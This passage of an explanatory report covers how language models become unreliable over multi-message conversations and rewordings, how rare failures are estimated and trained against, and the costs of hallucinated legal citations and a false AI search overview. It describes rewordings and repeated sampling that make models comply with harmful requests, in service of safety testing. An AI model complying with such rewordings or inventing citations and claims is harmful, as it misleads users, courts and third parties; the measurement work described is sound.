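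With one message, the 90th percentile is 95 and the 10th is 80, so aptitude is 95 and unreliability, the gap between the two, is 15. With several messages, aptitude is 90 and the 10th percentile is 20, so unreliability is 70. The average falls by 28 points, from 88 to 60, although aptitude falls by only 5.

The real results followed a similar pattern. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. In the published figures, averaged over the 15 models, the 90th percentile score fell from 76.2 with one message to 64.5 with several, and the 10th percentile score fell from 52.7 to 14.6. A good run therefore lost about 12 points and a bad run about 38.

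The small loss of aptitude can hide a large drop in how often a model succeeds, because four of the six tasks score each run as either 0 or 100. On those tasks, a model that solves an instruction in two runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100, the same as one that solves it every time. Dropping from ten successes to eight raises unreliability from 0 to 100, but dropping from eight to two changes neither measure.

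### What the controls rule out

Splitting a task also rewords it, which might lose information. To check this, Laban and colleagues put all the pieces in one message as a list. The models kept 95% of their original score on average, so rewording explains little of the 39% loss. However, the researchers had already discarded any instruction whose score fell by more than a fifth when given as a list, which makes the control a little weaker.

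Errors by the simulated user don't explain the loss either. In a check of 200 conversations, mistakes by the user or the grading software affected the outcome in about 2%.

The loss occurs even when a task is split into only two pieces. In a separate test on 31 complex instructions, GPT-4o's 10th-percentile score fell from 81 to 38 when the task came in two pieces, and to 19 when it came in eight.

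But splitting a task over several messages is not enough by itself to cause the problem. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received a German document two sentences at a time, they translated it as well as when they had the whole document. A new sentence does not change the translation of the earlier ones, whereas a new condition in a database query can change the whole query.

### Early guesses that the model builds on

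A model that knows only Jay's rate and his target may answer that he needs 3 hours. When it later learns that snowballs melt, it has to discard that answer. Laban and colleagues think models often fill in missing details with guesses, give a complete answer too early, and then patch it instead of starting again.

On the programming and mathematics tasks, models that first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation scored 31 on average, compared with 64 for those that waited until the last fifth. This comparison may exaggerate the harm of answering early. A correct answer ends the conversation, so if the fifths are based on the conversation's actual length, a correct first attempt always counts as a late one.

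Correct programs written over several messages were 27% longer on average than correct programs written from a single message, which is also consistent with patching.

A variant of the test gives better evidence. At the end of a failed conversation, the user tells the model that its answers were wrong and restates every detail in one list. GPT-4o then reached 77% on four of the tasks, compared with 91% when it was given the same list at the start of a new conversation. The information is the same in both cases, so the earlier conversation must have lowered the score.

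### Reminders and lower temperature

Restating everything at the end is hard in practice because a product can't predict which message will be last. Laban and colleagues therefore also had the user repeat all earlier details in every message, which raised GPT-4o's score only from 59% to 65%. Warning the model that the user might leave out details, and that it could ask for them, raised the score from 59% to 60%.

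Lowering the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 18 points to 3 when the task was given in a single message. When the task was given over several messages, unreliability fell only from 41 points to 30, even with both the model and the simulated user at zero. Some randomness remains at that setting, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

The most useful remedy for users is to start a new conversation. Laban and colleagues suggest first asking the model to gather all the requirements into one message, then pasting that message into the new conversation.

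### Results with newer models

Laban's team repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss in accuracy was 33%, down from 39% in the earlier experiment. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on the Python tasks.

*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found larger losses on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers. GPT-5.2 fell from about 91% to 48.5%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking from 94.7% to 60.8%. The pieces of each task came in a logical order, so a jumbled order can't explain the losses.

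They dispute the explanation, however. They think guessing early is a sensible response to an incomplete request, because most users would rather have a provisional answer than a string of questions. Problems arise when the simulated user doesn't object to a wrong guess and the model treats the next detail as approval. They added a second model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the first model answers. This raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6% and DeepSeek's to 81.9%.

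Liu, Zhu and colleagues also argue that better training alone can't close the gap, because the conversation lacks information about what the user wants. That information is missing early on, but in this experiment the user has revealed every necessary detail by the end. Training does seem to help. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to a split task as they would to the complete one. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance and largely kept their single-message abilities. For small models, at least, poor performance over several messages looks more like the result of a lack of suitable training than a necessary consequence of good single-message performance.

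The loss is smaller when the model answers questions from retrieved documents. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) turned 750 questions, each requiring several facts, into conversations and ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models. Answer quality, measured by how many words match the correct answer, fell by 11.7% on average. Aptitude fell by only 1.9 points, while unreliability rose by 47%, from 13.4 points to 19.7.

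The strongest model in that study, GPT-5.6 Luna, lost 5.4 points on average. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7, but its unreliability nearly doubled, so its average reflected little of the change. Failed searches accounted for only part of the loss. Answers were still 11.6 points worse over several messages when the software found all the relevant passages in both conditions.

### Whether simulated users exaggerate the problem

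Laban and colleagues call their experiment a stress test and admit that revealing one small detail at a time is unrealistic. They still expect real conversations to go worse, because real users may misunderstand the model, give up or never mention a necessary detail.

A more realistic simulator produced lower scores. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model on messages from real users and had it play the user in coding and mathematics conversations. GPT-4o scored 57.4% with this simulator, compared with 74.6% when an ordinary assistant model played the user. But some of that difference may come from flaws in the simulator. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found that simulators trained this way often stray from the task. They give an example in which this one ended the conversation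 before stating all the requirements, so the assistant lacked information it needed to complete the task.

Customer service tests also suggest that simulated users are too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated users volunteered all the relevant information and stayed patient when the agent made mistakes. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite phrases such as "please" in 39% of simulated users' messages, compared with 20% of real users'. But these results don't transfer directly to the split tasks, where the simulated user deliberately holds information back.

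The objection from Liu, Zhu and colleagues depends on how often real people correct a model. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied real conversations in which the assistant had challenged something the user said. Users who replied pushed back 19% of the time when the assistant was right and 24% when it was wrong. A simulator based on a GPT model pushed back 21% and 49% of the time, respectively. Real users may therefore correct fewer errors than simulated users would. But the users in the study were arguing about their own opinions and claims, and people may be quicker to notice when a model has misunderstood their request.

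Scores show a similar decline when real patients ask follow-up questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question in a conversation and 59.0 on the next. However, the follow-up questions may be harder. A direct test would have real people complete the same tasks in two ways, either giving every detail in one message or adding details over several messages as they normally would.

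### One request in eleven wordings

Even when the whole request fits in one message, a model's performance can vary with how people word it. In 2024, Cao and colleagues tested ChatGPT and six open models on ten paraphrases of each request. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases and people checked them. Each reply was scored by the estimated chance that a judge would prefer it to one from GPT-4 Turbo.

Llama-2-70B-chat scored 32% on the original wordings. Taking the best of the eleven wordings for each request gave 55%, and taking the worst gave 9%. Larger models had higher average scores but were no more consistent. The standard deviation across wordings was 13 points for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 16 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

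Cao and colleagues then tried to predict which wording would be worst. Knowing the worst wording for one model didn't help with another, since even the three Llama models had the same worst wording for only about 2% of requests. Neither how natural a wording looked to the model nor the model's internal activity predicted that wording's score. When asked which of two wordings would give a better reply, Llama-2-70B-chat was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

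Some of this difference may be due to chance. If a model's replies vary from run to run, the best and worst of eleven replies will differ even when the task's wording stays the same, and nobody can predict that difference from the wording.

One remedy was to combine the model's next-word probabilities across all the wordings to produce a single reply. For Llama-2-70B-chat, this raised the worst score from 9% to 31% and the average from 29% to 31%, but lowered the best from 55% to 31%. Losing the best score matters little to users, since they can't tell in advance which wording would achieve it. But for the 13-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 24% to 17%. The method also multiplies the computation needed.

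These models are now old, and newer evidence suggests that the software around a model can be more sensitive to wording than the model itself. When Handa and Azad rewrote each question as a list of clues, still in one message, answers without search scored 2.5 points lower. Answers with a basic keyword search scored 11.7 points lower, because the search missed passages it had found before. Three systems that first used a model to pick out names or keywords lost only 1.4 to 2.8 points.

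## Failures too rare for tests to show

The failures described so far were common enough to appear in tests of a few hundred tasks. A failure that happens once in 100,000 uses would probably not appear in a test that small, but a product used a million times a day would produce about ten such failures daily.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each use, and testers run n independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because any higher rate would produce a clean test less than one time in twenty. For large n the solution is −ln(0.05)/n, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the bound is about

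3/n

By the rule of three, if a model passes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by 1,000, or 0.3%. At a million uses a day, the model could therefore be failing up to about 3,000 times a day. The real number may be zero, and the test result is consistent with both. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses on average has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 trials, and it would then fail about 1,000 times a day.

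Reducing the bound to one failure a day would take three million clean trials.

The rule also assumes the trials are independent. Running 100 questions ten times each gives 1,000 results, but if the model always fails or always passes a given question, those results count as only 100 trials and the bound is 3%. The strongest models on Humanity's First Exam came close to this pattern. Imperfect grading also weakens the bound, which doubles if the grader misses half of all failures.

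More seriously, the bound applies only to the kind of use the testers sampled. Suppose 1% of real requests are in a language the test left out, and the model fails on half of them. It would fail 5,000 times a day, well above the supposed limit of 3,000, and running more of the same trials would never reveal those failures.

Small changes in wording can also make a rare failure much more likely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) collected 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests and estimated how often open models would comply. Some rewordings changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful reply to the original wording and a 19% chance with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

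Testers who run each request once also miss failures that come from sampling. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave one reply to each and always chose the most probable word. When Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

A model judged which replies were harmful, and even rare mistakes by the judge matter at this scale. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would find at least one "harmful" reply to 63% of the requests, even if the model being tested were perfectly safe. The real judge is probably more accurate than that, since it flagged replies to only 18% of the requests when testing another model, Olmo-3-7B.

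### Forecasting the worst of 100,000 queries

A test can give an early warning of rare failures if it measures how close each query came to producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, does this with a query's "elicitation probability", the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour.

The direct way to estimate the probability of a harmful reply is to draw many replies and count the harmful ones. For most of their experiments, the researchers used a method that takes less computation. They calculated the chance that the model would write one particular harmful sentence by multiplying its probabilities for each successive word, without sampling any replies. This underestimates the danger, because the model could convey the same information in other words.

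The next step is to forecast the highest elicitation probability among far more queries than the testers ran. Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the size of rare floods from short records, describes how the largest values in a sample grow with the size of the sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which is higher when p is higher. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For a broad class of distributions, the top end approximately follows a straight line:

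ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back into a probability.

On this line, the logarithm of p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest probability is 10^−8 and the highest is 10^−6. These mark the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 1,000, so a tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from −8 to −6. Shrinking it by another quarter gives 10^−4.5, or about 1 in 32,000, for the worst of 10,000 queries, and doing so again gives about 1 in 2,400 for the worst of 100,000. A tester who drew one reply per query in the original 1,000-query test would almost certainly have seen no failures.

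Even when the worst query is fairly safe, many small risks can add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this total risk, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all the queries, where p is each query's chance of a bad reply.

They tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the pretrained versions of both. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000.

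The remaining forecasts could be badly wrong. Across all the settings, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts missed by at most one power of ten, the others must have missed by an average of at least 3.5, or a factor of more than 3,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, did worse, with an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

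In a smaller experiment, the researchers estimated probabilities by sampling replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a method closer to real use. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst query would produce the behaviour more than half the time.

The largest of these forecasts covered hundreds of thousands of queries, whereas popular chatbots receive billions. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but checking would require billions of test queries. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source and did not study changes in user behaviour. The method therefore corrects for a test being small, but not for its queries differing from those in real use.

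### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Drawing thousands of replies to every query takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they use importance sampling, an old statistical method. They draw replies from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original produces a certain failure once in 10,000 replies and the altered version once in 10. Among 500 replies from the altered version, about 50 will be failures, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The estimated rate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 replies from the original, the failure would probably not have appeared at all.

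The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The method also worked for hallucination rates, though only on 20 leading questions. The reduction in replies was smaller there because hallucinations on those questions were not very rare. The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model rather than an altered one. They start many replies and periodically shift sampling towards the unfinished ones that seem most likely to end in failure.

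These methods estimate how often a given prompt leads to a bad reply, while the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, studies how often a bad prompt turns up. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates the chance that a random input makes a very small language model, with one to four layers, choose a particular next token. The probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure the true values. A one-in-a-billion output would appear only about four times in that many inputs, so the measurements for the rarest outputs are rough.

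Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. One uses importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the rare output. The other records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts and recombines the parts, so 1,000 records give a million artificial ones. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best.

The ranking changed in a later test on the same benchmark. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the known true values, which a developer would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often failed to find any input that produced the rarest outputs, so it estimated their probability as zero. The recombining method's estimates were never zero but tended to be too high.

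Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into a chain of more common steps. For example, a probability of one in 100 million can be split into eight steps that each have a probability of one in ten, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate each step. This method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombining method did better because its errors were overestimates. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release may therefore prefer the recombining method, but one with limited time to investigate alarms may not.

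In the longer term, ARC aims to estimate how likely rare behaviour is without running the model. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that calculates the approximate distribution of a network's outputs directly from its internal numbers. Sampling N inputs gives almost no information about events much rarer than 1 in N. With similar computing power, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in N to within 30%. But it works only on simple, untrained networks, whose internal numbers are random. Training creates patterns that the method doesn't account for, and ARC acknowledges that it is a long way from applying the method to leading models.

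### A higher average and a worse tail

Ordinary training does little to prevent rare failures because it usually maximises an average score, so a small improvement in common replies can outweigh a disaster in rare ones. Suppose two models' replies are scored from 0 to 100. Model A scores 92 on 99% of its replies and 0 on the rest. Model B scores 90 on 99% and 60 on the rest. Model A has the higher average, 91.1 against 89.7, so training that maximises the average would favour it despite its much worse failures.

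| | Average | Worst 50% | Worst 10% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 91.1 | 90.2 | 82.8 | 0 |
| Model B | 89.7 | 89.4 | 87.0 | 60 |

Training for the average favours A. A minimax rule, which chooses the option whose worst result is least bad, favours B.

The columns for the worst 50%, 10% and 1% give the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure from finance. CVaR at level α is the average score of the worst fraction α of outcomes. It equals the ordinary average when α is 100% and approaches the single worst outcome as α nears zero. Model B is better when α is below 31%, and model A is better above that. Choosing α therefore means deciding how much rare failures matter, much like choosing the penalty for a wrong answer.

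Training a model for a high average score does almost nothing to prevent very rare failures. If one reply in a million does damage worth 1,000 points, preventing it raises the average by only 0.001 points. Many rewards don't measure the damage at all. A right-or-wrong reward, for example, gives a trivial slip and a dangerous error the same score of zero. ARC also points out that training may never sample a very rare event, in which case the model gets no chance to learn to avoid it.

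### Training for the worst group

Developers can apply the minimax rule to groups of examples instead of single outcomes. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained models to minimise

max over groups g of L_g

where L_g is the average loss on group g. In one experiment, a model had to tell from photographs of celebrities whether a person's hair was blond or dark. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men, so a model could do well on average by treating blond hair as a sign of a woman. Standard training gave 94.8% accuracy overall but only 41.1% on the worst group.

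Switching to the worst-group objective made no difference at first. The network was large enough to memorise the training photographs, so its loss was near zero for every group, leaving nothing for the new objective to improve. The method worked only when the researchers prevented memorisation, for example by stopping training early. The table compares standard training with worst-group training that stopped early. Waterbirds consists of birds placed against misleading backgrounds, and MultiNLI tests whether a model can classify one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither.

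| | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | 94.8% → 91.8% | 41.1% → 88.3% |
| Waterbirds | 97.3% → 93.2% | 60.0% → 86.0% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% → 81.4% | 65.7% → 77.7% |

The loss in accuracy was small compared with the gain for the worst group, but it affected many more people. Blond men made up about 9 in every 1,000 photographs. If they were the worst group, the new training produced at least four more correct answers on them per 1,000 photographs, but about 34 more mistakes on everyone else. This is worthwhile only if consistently failing one group is much worse than spreading errors over everybody. Some of the loss was also avoidable. On Waterbirds, preventing memorisation with a strong penalty on large internal numbers gave 84.6% accuracy on the worst group and lowered average accuracy by only 0.7 points.

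The method requires someone to define the groups in advance, so it doesn't help a group that nobody thought to label. Researchers have since adapted it to language models. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty, so that easy and frequent ones don't dominate training. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (2026) groups training data by source and points out that the worst source changes as the model learns, so the training method must track it.

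### Training language models on their worst replies

CVaR doesn't need labelled groups, because it is calculated from whichever replies turn out worst. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared versions of Pythia-70M, a tiny language model with 70 million parameters, trained at different levels of α. One training run maximised the average score of the worst 10% of replies to each prompt. Another maximised the average of the worst 90%, which is close to the ordinary average.

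The table gives scores on three tasks: writing film reviews with a positive tone, replying safely to risky requests, and continuing a text without toxic language. Higher scores are better, so in the last row, where the scores are negative, those closer to zero are better.

| | Worst 20%, trained on worst 10% | Worst 20%, trained on worst 90% | Worst 80%, trained on worst 10% | Worst 80%, trained on worst 90% |
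|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Safe replies | 8.48 | 5.57 | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Non-toxic text | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.086 | −0.094 |

On film reviews, training on the worst 10% improved the worst replies. It also lowered the broader average by 0.10, but that loss could be chance, since those scores varied by about 0.25 between training runs. On safe replies, training on the worst 10% gave better results at every level reported, with much less variation, so it apparently improved the other replies too.

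However, the safety scores measure only harm, so a model that became vague or unhelpful could still score well. These results don't show whether the improvement made the model less useful.

Liu, Wu and colleagues also trained a single model that takes α as a setting, so an operator can make it more cautious for medical advice than for fiction. On the worst 20% of safe replies, it scored 8.54, almost the same as a model trained only for that level (8.58). Describing the desired level of caution in the prompt instead of training the model gave a score of only 0.98, though a larger model might follow the instruction better.

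Training on the worst 10% still depends on bad replies appearing during training, so it can't correct a failure that happens once in a million replies unless the developers generate about that many or find the failure another way. Better estimates of rare events could help. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind ARC's post, discusses using its estimates to train networks when rare events account for most of the loss.

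### Whether robustness must lower accuracy

Image recognition researchers have argued for years about whether improving a model's worst case necessarily lowers its average accuracy. In this debate, the worst case is the model's performance on images with small changes chosen to make it misclassify them. A model that still classifies the changed images correctly is called robust.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that accuracy and robustness can trade off in a simple setting, where a model sorts examples into two classes using one strong clue and many weak ones. Suppose the strong clue is right 90% of the time, and each of 10,000 weak clues is a number that averages 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with random noise of about 1. One weak clue is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 identifies the class more than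 99% of the time. An adversary who can shift every weak clue by 0.06 can make that average indicate the wrong class. A model that uses only the strong clue is just 90% accurate, but this adversary can't change its answers.

A more capable model cannot avoid the problem, because after the shift, a positive example whose strong clue is correct looks exactly like an unshifted negative example whose strong clue is misleading. A model that classifies the negative example correctly must therefore misclassify the positive one. If the strong clue is right with probability p and the model's ordinary error rate is δ, the model's accuracy against the adversary is at most δp/(1 − p). When p is 90%, a model with 99% ordinary accuracy is right at most 9% of the time under attack.

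*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the altered inputs in this example are not proper adversarial examples. If a change to an input makes the other class more likely to be correct, it is reasonable for the model to change its answer.

Another objection is that real images don't resemble the example. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that, in standard datasets, images of different classes are further apart than the changes an attacker is allowed to make. A model can therefore be both accurate and robust on those images, and the paper concludes that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" and attributes it to current training methods. But it acknowledges that very similar images from different classes may exist outside the test sets. Developers also may not be able to find such a model with reasonable effort, even though it can exist.

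The dispute depends on whether an allowed change to an input can change its correct answer. Adding the word "not" to a language model's input can reverse the correct answer, so the model should not ignore it. A true paraphrase leaves the correct answer unchanged, so a conflict like the one in Tsipras and colleagues' example cannot arise, and a model could in principle answer every wording correctly. When a paraphrase makes a model fail, the likely causes are limited capacity and too little training on such wordings.

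## Who bears the cost of a wrong answer

The person who asks a model a question isn't always the one harmed by its mistakes. If a lawyer files a brief that cites cases a model invented, the client can lose the lawsuit, and the other side has to spend money looking for cases that don't exist. Court decisions are the best public record of such errors. A simple check would have caught most of them.

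### Invented cases in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about filings that contain AI hallucinations, usually fake citations. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, normally includes a case only if the court found or implied that somebody relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin makes some exceptions for decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database omits fake citations that no court discussed, so the true number is higher.

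The entries include warnings as well as penalties. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October, when it had 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of these and lawyers for 587. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction. The median sum was $3,000 among the 158 entries that listed one.

Most decisions don't identify the tool. Among the entries involving lawyers, 117 do. About half of these name ChatGPT or another GPT model, but roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, such as the Westlaw and Lexis tools whose error rates Magesh and colleagues measured.

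The largest sum came from a family dispute over an Oregon winery, in which Joanne Couvrette sued her two brothers for control and $12 million. Her lawyers filed three briefs containing 15 references to nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. After the brothers' lawyers pointed this out, her lead lawyer removed the false material and refiled, which the judge called an attempted cover-up. In December 2025 the judge dismissed the case with prejudice, so Couvrette cannot bring it again. She said she would appeal.

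The lead lawyer received a $15,500 penalty, and the costs and fees came to $94,704.38, according to Mealey's' *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026). A second lawyer had to pay 15% of the costs and fees, although he said he had neither written nor reviewed the briefs. The client, Couvrette, may also have been at fault. The brothers argued that she had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself, and her lawyers offered no evidence against this.

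In most cases the other side recovers much less. A payment of $3,000 covers perhaps a day of a lawyer's time, and some of it goes to the court as a fine. Judge Linda Kevins of New York, quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), warned that these errors waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court. They can also harm the reputation of judges whose names appear on invented opinions.

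### More use and less checking

Models invent fewer references than they did in 2023, but the number of court cases rose steeply until early 2026. Before Charlotin started the database in April 2025, two or three cases appeared each month. By May 2026 there were about five a day, according to Fortune (2026).

The number of bad filings that reach a court depends on how many people use AI and how many check its output, as well as on the model's error rate. Suppose lawyers write 10,000 filings with AI, 10% of the drafts contain an invented citation, and nobody checks 20% of the flawed drafts. Then 200 bad filings reach the courts. Now suppose lawyers write 100,000 filings with a better model, and only 3% of the drafts contain an invented citation. If nobody checks 30% of the flawed drafts, 900 bad filings reach the courts, more than four times as many as before, even though the error rate has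 fallen by more than two thirds.

People may check less because models have improved. A lawyer who finds a fake case in every third draft will keep looking for them, but may stop if only one draft in a hundred contains one. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out that checking also takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save. It cites a March 2026 study in which service workers failed to check AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

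Lawyers who know the risk sometimes cite invented cases anyway. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite invented cases again and then, according to a justice, cited one in the next sentence. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that another lawyer was sanctioned the same week for continuing to cite them after a warning.

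The number of new cases per quarter has since started to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a pace that would give about 200 for the whole quarter, though decisions can take time to reach the database. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases "all things considered".

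The fall may also reflect a change in the kind of error. In February, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that the errors are now often false quotations or misstatements of law. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) describes these as hard to discover. Searching for a case's name exposes an invented case but not a false quotation from a real one, so some of these errors will never enter the database.

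### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

No opposing lawyer checks a consultant's report. In 2025 Deloitte Australia reviewed the computer system that the country's employment department uses to automate penalties for welfare recipients, under a contract worth about A$440,000. Its report included a made-up quote from a federal court judgment and cited academic papers that did not exist, according to CFO Dive.

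A welfare academic noticed the errors and told a journalist. Emails released by the department, DEWR, show that it forwarded the journalist's enquiry to Deloitte and asked for a response the same day. According to BusinessNow.mt, the corrected report disclosed the use of software based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the original had not mentioned.

Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, or about 22% of the contract. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm therefore had a procedure for human review, but people skipped it.

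The department maintained that the substance of the report still stood. That may be true, but readers cannot check a claim against an invented reference, even if the claim is right. Someone outside the contract also had to do the checking that the department had paid for.

### Google's AI Overviews before a Munich court

Google often places an AI Overview, a summary written by a model, above its search results. In January 2026, when people typed the name of a Munich publisher's online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview for that search answered yes, described the supposed scam and told readers what to do about it. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning that did not concern the publisher.

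The publisher complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the publisher to an online form, which the publisher submitted. On 10 February a search still produced similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

On 28 May the regional court, LG München I (2026), issued an interim injunction ordering Google to stop making most of the disputed statements. Each violation can lead to a fine of up to €250,000. The publisher had not asked for damages in these proceedings.

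German case law normally protects a search engine from liability for the pages it lists until somebody alerts it to an obvious violation, because the operator can't check the whole web. The Munich court ruled that this protection did not cover the overview, which had its own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages made. Google could have found the error by comparing the overview with its sources. The court also noted that people can use a search engine without overviews, so making Google liable for them would not threaten search.

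Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this because a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it. It compared the users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper, and added that overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

Another reason was that the publisher would otherwise have had little protection. It could not sue the websites Google had used, since none of them had made the false claims.

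The court did not settle whether Google's duty to check begins only when somebody complains, because this publisher had complained. The ruling was not final, as Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable for AI-generated* (2026) reports that Google said it would appeal. Google told reporters that it invests heavily so that the "vast majority" of overviews are accurate (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). That may well be true, but it concerns average accuracy, and the court was ruling on one overview's statements about one publisher.

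A Berlin court took a different view a few days later, rejecting trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results on the grounds that users see them as summaries of other websites. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds the Berlin approach more realistic and warns that Munich's could encourage providers to restrict too much. The courts applied different laws, so both decisions could stand.

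### Four ways to deploy the same model

Suppose a company has 10,000 queries and a model that has high confidence in its answers to 8,000 of them and low confidence in the other 2,000. It would get 40 of the high-confidence answers wrong (0.5%) and 460 of the low-confidence ones (23%). The company can let the model answer everything, have it abstain when its confidence is low, pay people to review every answer, or not deploy it.

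As before, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L, but an abstention now loses 0.2 points because it wastes some of the user's time. Each review also loses 0.2 points. If a right answer saves ten minutes, 0.2 points represents two minutes. Reviewers catch and correct 90% of the errors. Not deploying the model scores zero, assuming for now that the company's existing way of handling the queries makes no errors.

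| | Right | Wrong | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 10 | Score, L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 9,500 | 500 | 9,000 | 4,500 | −490,500 |
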